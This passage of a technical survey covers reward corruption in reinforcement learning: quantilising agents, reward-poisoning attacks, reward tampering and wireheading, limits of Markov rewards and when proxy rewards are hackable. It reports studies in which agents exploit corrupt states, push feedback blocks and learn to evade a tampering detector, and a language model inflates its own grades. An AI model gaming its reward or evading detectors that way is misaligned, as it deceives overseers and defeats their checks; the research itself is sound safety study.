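If the true rewards are learnable, the Bayesian agent that failed before has sublinear regret. A simpler agent could first learn the true rewards and then run a standard algorithm, whose regret grows roughly as √t. The Bayesian agent minimises average regret over all the worlds it considers possible. If its regret grew in proportion to t in even one of them, its average regret would eventually exceed the simpler agent's.

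The result depends on errors that come from the place where the agent receives a reading, as with a faulty sensor. A supervisor who is wrong about showers in every room does not meet this condition, because all the readings then agree and are all false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result about agents that answer questions. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent gives the answers the evaluator believes, even where they are false.

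### A random choice among good states

When there is no second source of readings, Everitt and colleagues use quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 for agents that optimise less aggressively. Their quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

Suppose that high rewards are common, as before. Then about (1 − δ)|S| or more of the |S| states pass the threshold, and at most q of them are corrupt. In the worst case the corrupt ones are worth 0 and the rest are worth δ, so the average regret is at most

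$$1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,|S|}\right).$$

A high threshold raises the reward from a sound state but leaves fewer sound states to choose from. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, regret is at most about 0.06. If two rooms out of ten are corrupt, the upper bound is 0.69, but the agent does better than that in the world where the Bayesian agent did badly. The threshold is about 0.55, so the five rooms with observed rewards of 0.6 or more qualify. Their true rewards are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.62. The expected regret is therefore 0.38, compared with 0.9 for the other two agents.

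Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximiser seeks out. It would bring no benefit if corrupt states were scattered by chance. But the agent has to randomise over states, not actions. If one button leads to a sound state and 99 lead to the shower, an agent that presses buttons at random nearly always ends up in the shower, whereas a quantiliser chooses between the two states with equal probability.

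Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantiliser with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that they set to take a random action 10% of the time, and with a softmax version of Q-learning, which more often chooses actions it estimates to be better. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last column gives the average true reward from choosing among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles with equal probability.

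| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The Q-learning agent observed a reward of about 0.92 in all three grids, but its true reward was almost zero. With two or four goals, the quantiliser's true reward was roughly what it would get by choosing each goal tile and the corrupt tile equally often. With one goal and a high threshold, its true reward was far lower than that, so it must have picked the corrupt tile much more than half the time. The regret bound doesn't cover these grids, because most of their tiles have a reward of only 0.1.

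The averages also obscure the risk in any single run. Even with four goals, a mean of 0.74 suggests that the agent settled on the corrupt tile in nearly one run in five. That failure rate may be acceptable if a wrong choice only wastes time, but not if the corrupt state is dangerous. The agent also has to visit every state, including the corrupt one, before it chooses.

Real agents usually can't earn reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues define a quantiliser that chooses among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. Otherwise, many different policies might all exploit the same corrupt state. The quantiliser must first estimate the value of every stationary policy, so they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also objects that a designer can keep adjusting the threshold for better performance until the agent suddenly fails,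 and that a quantiliser has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that such methods will reduce performance too much because they weaken all of an agent's planning, including the useful parts.

Adding randomness during training is a less demanding alternative, but it did not work for Çağatan and Zhao. They gave language models a bonus for varied outputs while training them on the visible reward of four safety gridworlds. With a small bonus, the models still converged on the same exploits in the absent-supervisor grid and the boat race. A bonus ten times larger made them produce incoherent text.

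### Other limits on corruption

A designer may know something about how the true reward varies between states. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the true rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between them, and that corrupt states violate this limit more than any uncorrupted state does. In their test grid, true rewards fall from 10 to 6 with distance from the goal, but two corners with a true reward of 6 have an observed reward of 11. Each corner's observed reward is therefore four or five points above those of its neighbours, when the limit is one.

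Their algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate the limit and works down the list, marking states as corrupt until no violations remain. It replaces each false reading with the lowest reward that the uncorrupted states allow. An ordinary agent earned a true reward of 48 on this grid. With the algorithm it earned 64, as much as an agent that saw the true reward, although it needed 57,000 episodes instead of about 31,000. As with local generalisation in the work on asking a mentor, the designer must supply a suitable measure of distance. A sensor error that grows slowly from one state to the next could also escape detection.

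Another possibility is to limit the total amount of corruption. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who alters rewards to make a learner follow a chosen policy. The attack that needs the least corruption leaves that policy's rewards alone and makes every alternative look worse. The attacker then alters rewards only when the learner tries an alternative, which a good learner does less and less often.

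This attack works only in some environments. Suppose each action has a known feature value, 0.5 for the action the attacker prefers and 1 for the other, and the learner assumes that reward is proportional to this value. The true rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. If the attacker leaves the 0.4 unchanged, the learner's model implies a reward of 0.8 for the other action, which still looks better. For worlds where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an optimisation problem whose solution shows whether an attack can succeed with little corruption of the rewards. Where it can't, the total corruption needed grows in proportion to time, even against a standard learner with no special defences.

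### Agents that change their own reward

In the original model, the corruption in each state is fixed, so the shower short-circuits the sensor only while the robot stands in it. An agent might also alter the machinery that produces its reward, with effects that last after it leaves that state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) models this with a grid of rocks and diamonds where the agent's actions can change how much reward each object brings. Nothing in an ordinary MDP marks such an action as tampering, so the designer has to specify which part of the world implements the reward and what that part was supposed to do.

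*REALab* (2020) extends the corrupt reward MDP so that an agent can send queries and receive other kinds of feedback, all of which it may be able to corrupt. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this model to adapt decoupled feedback to neural networks. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and it learns only from the rating. The rating must account for long-term consequences because the agent does not look ahead.

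Suppose the supervisor rates working 1 and pressing a button 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary agent receives 10 for pressing and 1 for working, so it learns to press. Now suppose the action the agent takes and the action the supervisor rates are drawn independently, and the agent presses the button 30% of the time. The button then adds an average of 3 to either action's rating. Working averages 4 and pressing averages 3, so the agent learns to work.

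The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. If the button added 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, pressing would average 3 and working 1, and the agent would again learn to press. Uesato and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem as the reason for making an assumption of this kind.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Feedback is stored as the distance between two movable blocks, so an agent can falsify the feedback by pushing a block.

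| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Rated on the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Rated on a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The third and fourth agents use policy gradients, a method that makes well-rated actions more likely. A Q-learning version of decoupled approval tampered in 12% of episodes. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental contact. The detector was a neural network that penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode when it was more than 50% confident. It worked well on an agent trained without it, but one trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. The ratings came from a network trained on the true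 rewards, so the experiment shows what decoupling achieves when the supervisor's judgement is good.

*MONA* (2025) develops the idea of a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted supervisor. The agent optimises only its immediate reward plus the supervisor's estimate of how much each action improves its prospects. It therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick that increases its reward later, unless the supervisor approves of the preparation. In one of the paper's test worlds, a four-by-four grid, an agent can block a camera and then collect the reward for a single task twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that ordinary training produced this trick in 91.5% of cases. With exact approval, the agent never used it and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

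Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned model of it. The best of these agents never used the trick either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned enough to use the trick.

Language models can control their reward more directly if they grade their own work. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that if some action always produces the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r < 1 per step, then each step of honest work earns at least 1 − r less than that action would. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries and used its own grades as the reward. The reward rose to about 0.95, but externally measured quality was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when external grades were the reward.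 When the model graded itself but its grades did not affect its reward, it had no incentive to inflate them, yet it still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades determined its reward.

The lemma suggests a simple remedy, which is to limit how much reward an agent can gain by tampering so that honest work earns more. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in a small grid where an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, the agent could earn up to 0.75 in total for reducing artificial "needs". One extra action reset the needs to zero, so taking it at the start earned the full 0.75. Solving the task earned more than that in all 200 sampled layouts.

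The trained agents still learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs when the extra action was available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The best policy in a smaller version of the grid is to press the button once or twice and then go to the goal, but most of the trained agents never stopped acting almost at random. Metoyer's comparison of returns assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven view, which may explain some of the difficulty. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agents learned the task in every run.

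## Tasks that no reward function can express

A designer has to express a task as a reward function, and for some tasks no suitable function exists. This is true even if the reward signal is accurate, the agent has unlimited time to learn and no mistake is permanent.

### The reward hypothesis

Much of reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that a reward function can express any task. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine this claim with a story about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice knows what she wants, but she can tell Bob only by choosing a reward for each state and action. Such a reward is called Markov because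 it ignores everything that happened earlier.

Alice's task can take three forms.

| Form of the task | Example | What the reward must do |
|---|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Either of two patrol routes will do | Make all of them optimal and every other policy worse |
| An ordering of policies | Some are good, some tolerable, some forbidden | Give them values in the same order |
| An ordering of trajectories (runs of fixed length) | Reach the goal in 30 steps, or else a nearer one in 20 | Give them returns in the same order |

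The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, and their value is measured from a fixed starting state. Abel and colleagues prove that for each form of task, there is an environment and a task of that form that no Markov reward function can express.

### Two rooms and two arms

Two states are enough for the proof. Suppose a robot patrols rooms A and B, changing rooms at every step whatever it does. In each room it works with its left or its right arm. The owner wants to spread the wear across both arms, so the robot should use one arm in A and the other in B, either way round. The acceptable policies are LR (left in A, right in B) and RL, and the unacceptable ones are LL and RR.

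When γ = 0.9 and the agent starts in A, every policy gives a discounted total of 5.26 steps in A and 4.74 in B. Let a_L be the reward for using the left arm in A, and define the other rewards the same way.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| LR | Yes | 5.26 a_L + 4.74 b_R |
| RL | Yes | 5.26 a_R + 4.74 b_L |
| LL | No | 5.26 a_L + 4.74 b_L |
| RR | No | 5.26 a_R + 4.74 b_R |

The two acceptable policies together contain the same four terms as the two unacceptable ones, so

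$$V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR).$$

If LR and RL are both optimal, with value V*, then the values of LL and RR add up to 2V*. Neither value can exceed V*, so both equal V*, and the unacceptable policies are optimal too. The equation also rules out the weaker requirement that every acceptable policy have a higher value than every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable policies differ in value.

The same sum works for two-step trajectories, whose returns have the form a + 0.9b. Changing the discount factor or the way the rooms connect does not help Alice either. If LR and RL both visit room B, then either arm is an optimal choice in either room, and in an MDP any combination of optimal choices is optimal, including LL and RR. If LR never leaves A, it behaves like LL and has the same value, and likewise for RL and RR.

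This argument implies that, in worlds where every policy visits every state, a reward can make exactly the acceptable policies optimal only if the task amounts to a separate list of allowed actions for each state. Alice can then give a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others. She can express "Use the left arm in A and either arm in B" this way. She cannot express "Use different arms", because what is allowed in B depends on what the robot does in A.

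Abel and colleagues also describe a grid task in which the robot may choose any of the four directions but must always move in that direction. If the robot may start in any cell, all four moves must be optimal in every cell, which makes any zigzag optimal too. The example is weaker when the robot has one known starting cell and never slips, because Alice can then reward straight lines leading away from that cell. The task remains inexpressible only in the technical sense that the reward cannot distinguish policies that differ in cells the robot never enters.

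Not every finite environment has an inexpressible task. In a world with one state, Alice can express any set of acceptable actions by giving those actions a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore overstates the theorem when it restates it as if every finite environment had such a task.

### Finding the reward, or proving there is none

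Because value is linear in the visit counts, a computer can settle whether a given task is expressible. Abel and colleagues compute the visit counts F of the relevant policies and treat the rewards R as unknowns. They then look for the largest margin ε that satisfies

$$\langle R, F^{g}\rangle = \langle R, F^{g'}\rangle, \qquad \langle R, F^{b}\rangle + \varepsilon \le \langle R, F^{g}\rangle$$

for all acceptable policies g and g′ and all unacceptable policies b, with rewards kept within a fixed range. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. If the largest ε is positive, the solution is a reward that expresses the task. If it is zero, no such reward exists. For the robot with two arms, adding the inequalities for LL and RR and using the equation above gives 2ε ≤ 0.

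Ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 policies, but the program only has to include the unacceptable ones that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Each acceptable policy has at most 20 such neighbours. They are enough because changing one state's action at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without lowering its value along the way. On the way from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one, the last unacceptable policy is one of these neighbours. If every acceptable policy beats the neighbours, it also beats all the other unacceptable policies.

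The computing time is polynomial in the length of Alice's list, but that list could be enormous for a wish like "any policy that never floods the building." Alice also needs the transition probabilities to compute the visit counts.

If she insists on simple rewards, the problem becomes much harder. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a reward fits an ordering of policies is NP-hard when every reward must be 0 or 1. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a single choice between gambles:

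1. One action leads to a state that the ordering forces to be worth 0, and another to a state that it forces to be worth 1.
2. For each logical variable, an action leads with equal chance to a "true" state or a "false" state. The ordering puts this action strictly between the first two, so exactly one of its states is worth 1.
3. For each condition, such as "x or y or z", an action leads with equal chance to the three matching states. It must beat the action worth 0, so at least one of the three is worth 1.

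Rewards that fit the ordering are therefore a solution to the puzzle.

Alice may also want one reward function for several possible environments. She can put the constraints for all of them into one linear program, but it may have no solution even if the task is expressible in each environment separately. In the proof, a robot is in room X or room Y and must take action 1 in X and action 2 in Y. In one environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", so a robot that follows the rule ends up in X for good, and Alice can reward it for being there. In the other environment the effects are reversed and the robot ends up in Y, so no single reward for being in a room works in both.

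This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. If Alice can reward actions, she can give a reward of 1 for action 1 in X and for action 2 in Y, which removes the conflict. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards on actions, but don't prove it.

### How common are inexpressible tasks?

To estimate how many tasks a reward function can express, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, and ran the linear program on each set. The environments normally had four states and three actions, and each task normally had two acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. More were expressible when acceptable policies only had to beat the others. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and fell most strikingly as those policies became less alike.

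The two-room argument explains the last trend. If two acceptable policies differ in k states and both visit all of them, any reward function that makes both policies optimal also makes all 2^k combinations of their choices in those states optimal. When k is four, there are 16 such policies, but Alice wanted only two of them to be optimal.

Abel and colleagues take the results as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived cases, though they warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. The experiment also can't show how often real designers will encounter such tasks, because a random set of policies rarely corresponds to anything a person would want.

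Another experiment shows that even an expressible task may need an unusual reward. In a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, the robot slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were so cautious that, next to the fire, the robot steered at right angles to the way it needed to go and relied on slipping to make progress. Q-learning quickly found one of these policies with the reward from the linear program, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

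### Adding memory

The two-armed robot fails only because its state doesn't record what it did in the previous room. Suppose the state also records which arm it used last, and the owner gives a reward of 1 whenever it changes arms. LR and RL then have a value of 9, while LL and RR have a value of 0. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) develop this kind of remedy in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, a summary of the original paper, Abel and his co-authors suggest using the linear program to detect when a state description is missing something the task needs.

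A more general tool is the reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the run and stores just enough of its history to make the reward Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a mining robot that receives a reward of 1 for bringing gold to market and 1.1 for platinum, but only if it completes the steps in the right order and avoids the traps. The designer has to know which facts about the past matter, and storing them enlarges the state space. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten can multiply it by 1,024.

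Which goals need no extra memory? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give an exact answer in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles between them. Four of their five conditions are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** any two options are comparable.
- **Transitivity:** preferences never run in a circle.
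- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- **Continuity:** some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one.

These four guarantee a utility u for whole histories, but not a reward for each step. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, supplies that. In terms of utility, it requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories X and Y multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor:

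$$u(t\cdot X) - u(t\cdot Y) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(X) - u(Y)\big), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. They also give a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

The even-wear task violates the fifth condition. After a left-arm step in A, the owner prefers the right arm in B, and after a right-arm step, the owner prefers the left arm in B. But in both cases the formula multiplies the same difference between the two options by a factor that is never negative, so the preference cannot reverse. If the state records which arm was used last, using the right arm after the left and using it after the right are different steps, and the conflict disappears. Whether the reward hypothesis holds therefore depends partly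 on what the designer includes in the state.

### Limits and strict priorities

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three classes of task that include safety requirements. They require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, including those that randomise, and not only to make the right policy optimal. A designer can make any single deterministic policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for following it, but must already know the policy to do so. Training also rarely reaches the optimum in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies affects which one the designer gets.

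One class is tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of them. This excludes most safety limits. For example, a warehouse robot can take a fast or a slow route on each trip. The fast route earns 1 more but causes a collision on 2% of trips, while the slow route never causes one. The owner wants as much speed as possible with an average of at most one collision per 100 trips. The best policy takes the fast route half the time.

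No penalty for collisions makes this policy the only optimal one. With a penalty of c per collision, the fast route is worth 1 − 0.02c more than the slow one. The robot therefore always takes the slow route if c is above 50 and always takes the fast route if c is below 50, which causes twice the permitted number of collisions. At exactly 50, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, including always going fast. An owner can still keep the robot within the limit by setting c above 50, but this gives up all the extra speed. Bowling and colleagues use a similar small example to show that objectives with limits can violate both independence and continuity.

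Strict priorities are another case, as when an owner wants safety first and considers speed only when two policies are equally safe. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) model this with an outcome so bad that no gain can justify any extra chance of it. This violates continuity, because no gamble that includes the disaster is as good as a safe but mediocre outcome. They prove that the agent then needs only two numbers to compare policies, the probability of staying safe and, to break ties, the expected reward. Under a standard discounting assumption, some deterministic policy that needs no memory is still optimal, whereas a limit on collisions may require randomising.

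In a known, fixed environment, a single reward may be enough to get the best policy. If speed can add at most 10 to the reward, and any two deterministic policies that differ in risk differ by at least 0.001, a penalty above 10,000 always puts safety first. If the difference could be as small as one in a billion, the penalty must exceed ten billion. The designer therefore needs to know how small the relevant risks can be, and this same requirement makes "never" so hard to learn. Under strict priority, the agent would also give up all its useful work for a negligible reduction in risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody would trade against each other, and that these may be uncommon.

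### Aversion to risk

An ordinary agent maximises its average return, so it prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a certain 5. A cautious owner might instead value a return G at √G, which makes the certain option worth 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that adjusting the rewards cannot produce this caution. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, then the returns of one are a rescaled and shifted version of the returns of the other. Taking the square root changes returns in a way that rescaling and shifting cannot match, so no reward function can express the owner's preferences.

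The problem is again a lack of memory. Leaving discounting aside, the first unit of return raises the square root of the return by 1, and the second raises it by only 0.41. A Markov reward must be the same for the same action in the same state, however much the agent has already earned. Adding the running total to the state solves this. In some known environments, a suitable reward can exist without that addition. One example is a tree of choices where the agent earns nothing more after the last choice and only one route leads to each state, so the state already shows how much the agent has earned. Risk aversion matters for safety when a good average would otherwise hide a rare, large loss.

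### Keeping a way back

The third class is the most relevant to irreversible mistakes. Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what the agent *could* do, and their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, the designer can work out which states the agent cannot return from and penalise them. But no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on the environment.

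Two buildings each have a Left room, where a robot starts, and a Right room. In the first building the door between them opens from both sides, and in the second it locks behind a robot that crosses. One robot stays in Left, and another crosses once and then stays in Right. Neither tries to go back, so each produces the same states and actions in both buildings, and any reward on states and actions gives it the same value in both. But the owner objects to crossing only in the second building, where the robot couldn't return, so no such reward can express the owner's preference across both buildings.

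Listing the states from which the agent cannot return requires a detailed model of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. Skalse and Abate argue that modal tasks are worth the effort because a rule against states from which the robot could quickly get into danger is more robust than a rule against only the dangerous states. If a simulator slightly underestimates a hazard, the first rule still leaves a safety margin. They point out that work on avoiding side effects, such as pushing a box permanently into a corner, also involves modal tasks.

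Agents can still learn tasks in all three classes by optimising something other than a single Markov reward. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for strict priorities, limits, risk aversion and some modal tasks. However, no alternative is best for everything. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot, and the most expressive formalisms are probably intractable to optimise in general.

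## When a proxy reward can be optimised safely

Even when some reward function expresses a task exactly, the designer may be unable to write it down. The agent then trains on a proxy that leaves things out or rounds them off, like the points for arrow tiles in the boat race. It would help to know before training whether a proxy is close enough to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues propose a strict test. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

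$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy that raises its value can lower the true value. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same value when their true values differ, or different values when their true values are the same. Whether a proxy is unhackable depends on which policies the agent might adopt.

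### A robot that cleans three rooms

A household robot can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Each list below gives the rewards for cleaning these rooms, in that order, and the robot never randomises.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | Ignoring the kitchen can at most cancel out a lead of one room |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms by 1 to 0, but its true value is 1 against 2 |
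| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen by 2 to 1, but their true value is 2.5 against 3 |

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail that stays in. Even then, with the proxy [1, 1, 0], the robot can get the highest possible score and leave the kitchen dirty.

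This proxy also stops being safe once the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, and another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy value, 0.5 against 0.4, but the lower true value, 0.5 against 1.4.

Excluding such half-hearted policies, on the grounds that a well-trained agent would not adopt them, does not stop the proxy from ranking policies incorrectly. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen has a proxy value of 2 and a true value of 2. If it instead skips the attic 1% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, its proxy value falls to 1.99 and its true value rises to 2.99. Both policies are almost deterministic and nearly optimal by the proxy, but the proxy ranks the worse one higher.

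### Why almost every proxy fails

Skalse and colleagues' general theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. They prove that if two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in it the same value, then both rank all the policies in the set identically. This holds in every finite MDP.

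The proof uses the fact that value is linear in the visit counts:

1. Policies with equal value lie on a flat slice through the polytope of visit counts. If the counts change by a small amount v, the value changes by ⟨R, v⟩.
2. Because the set contains an open set, there is a point in it from which the counts can move a little in every direction that the balance equations allow.
3. Draw the slice of equal proxy value and the slice of equal true value through that point. If they differ, they cross and divide the surroundings into four wedges. In one wedge the proxy value is higher than at the point and the true value is lower, which gives a reversed pair.
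4. The two slices must therefore coincide. The rewards then rank nearby policies either identically or in exactly the opposite order, and the opposite order is hackable. Linearity extends the identical ranking from this small region to the whole set.

Switching the cleaning robot from the better policy to the worse one raises the attic's count by 0.1 and lowers the kitchen's by 1. The proxy value rises by 0.1 and the true value falls by 0.9, so this change points into the bad wedge.

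According to the theorem, a proxy can be optimised safely only if it gives every policy the same value or its value is a positive multiple of the true value plus a constant. Even a small error can make a proxy unsafe. When the true reward is [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 1, 0.99] fails because it values cleaning the attic 99.5% of the time at 0.995 and always cleaning the kitchen at 0.99, although the first policy has the lower true value.

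### A finite choice of policies

By Skalse and colleagues' second theorem, however, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite MDP. As first published, the theorem required only that two policies on the list have different visit counts.

The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every preference. Two policies must tie before their order reverses, so at the first tie no preference has reversed yet. In the cleaning example, suppose the kitchen's reward falls from 1 towards −1. At 0, cleaning the kitchen as well as the attic adds no reward, and below 0 it reduces the total, so [1, 1, 0] is the last safe proxy on this path.

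*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem. If the list contains only two policies, any reward ranks them in the true order, ranks them in the opposite order or ties them, so no proxy of the required kind exists. The same is true whenever all the visit counts lie on one line, because the rewards that tie every policy then separate the true reward from its negative, and every path between the two must pass through such a reward. If the visit counts do not lie on one line, a path can avoid these rewards, and the original proof works. The eight cleaning policies meet this condition, as do most lists of interest.

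The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a designer who wanted to check a particular proxy by comparing pairs of policies would need the true reward to do it. Nor can one simplify a reward at will. Skalse and colleagues define a simplification as a proxy that turns some strict preferences into ties and keeps all existing ties. (By this definition [1, 1, 0] doesn't simplify [1, 1, 1], because it separates the attic from the kitchen.) They examine a world with two rooms, where each action takes the robot to the room it names, the start is random and γ = 0.5. The four deterministic policies are to go always Left, go always Right, stay put, or keep switching. From their visit counts one can work out that

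$$J(\text{Left}) + J(\text{Right}) = 1.5\,J(\text{stay}) + 0.5\,J(\text{switch}).$$

Suppose the true order, from worst to best, is Left, stay, Right, switch. A designer can tie Left with stay. But if the designer tied stay with Right, the equation would put Left halfway between stay and switch, even though Left is supposed to be the worst. Only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of these policies are possible under any reward.

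### Planning with an imperfect model

A designer may have the right reward and still train the agent in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the matching definition for this case. The real transition probabilities and those in the agent's model are exploitable if some policy has a higher expected reward than another in reality but a lower one in the model.

The proof for rewards does not carry over, because value is not linear in the transition probabilities. But value is still a smooth function of the policy, a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so one can compare how small changes to a policy affect its real value and its value in the model. If a change raises one value and lowers the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. The paper proves that if the two values always rise together throughout an open set, reality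 and the model rank all policies identically. So on any set of policies that contains an open set, every model that ranks the policies differently from reality is exploitable, unless all policies have the same value in reality or all have the same value in the model.

The paper's example has three states. The robot starts in a random state, gets a reward of 1 for each step in state 0, and discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9. The table gives the real probabilities of moving to states 0, 1 and 2.

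| From state | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

One of the models blurs these numbers by multiplying each by 0.7 and adding 0.1. The paper compares only policies that choose action 0 with the same probability in every state, and the blurred model ranks these correctly. Two other models, found by random search, rank some pairs in the wrong order even among these policies.

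With a wider choice of policies, the blurred model fails too. Let the robot normally choose action 0, with one kind of exception:

| Exception | Real value | Value in the blurred model |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 on 10% of visits to state 0 | 5.32 | 4.63 |
| Action 1 on 40% of visits to state 2 | 5.35 | 4.58 |

Blurring makes the effects of each action fade sooner. In this example, the blurred model ranks policies exactly as the real world would with a discount factor of 0.63. It therefore gives too little weight to later rewards, but the resulting loss is only 0.03.

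Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does not restore a general guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two states, with a reward for action 0 in state 0 and for action 1 in state 1. One of the three policies always earns the reward, one never does, and one always chooses action 0, so it earns the reward only in state 0. Their order is the same under all transition probabilities, so no model can be both unexploitable and rank them differently. The missing guarantee does no harm here, because no modelling error could mislead an agent that had only these three policies. With other short lists, modelling errors can be dangerous. For example, one policy might choose a safe action in state 0, while another chooses an action with a small chance of sending the robot permanently to a worthless state. A model that swaps the two actions reverses the order of the two policies.

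### How far ahead a model can be trusted

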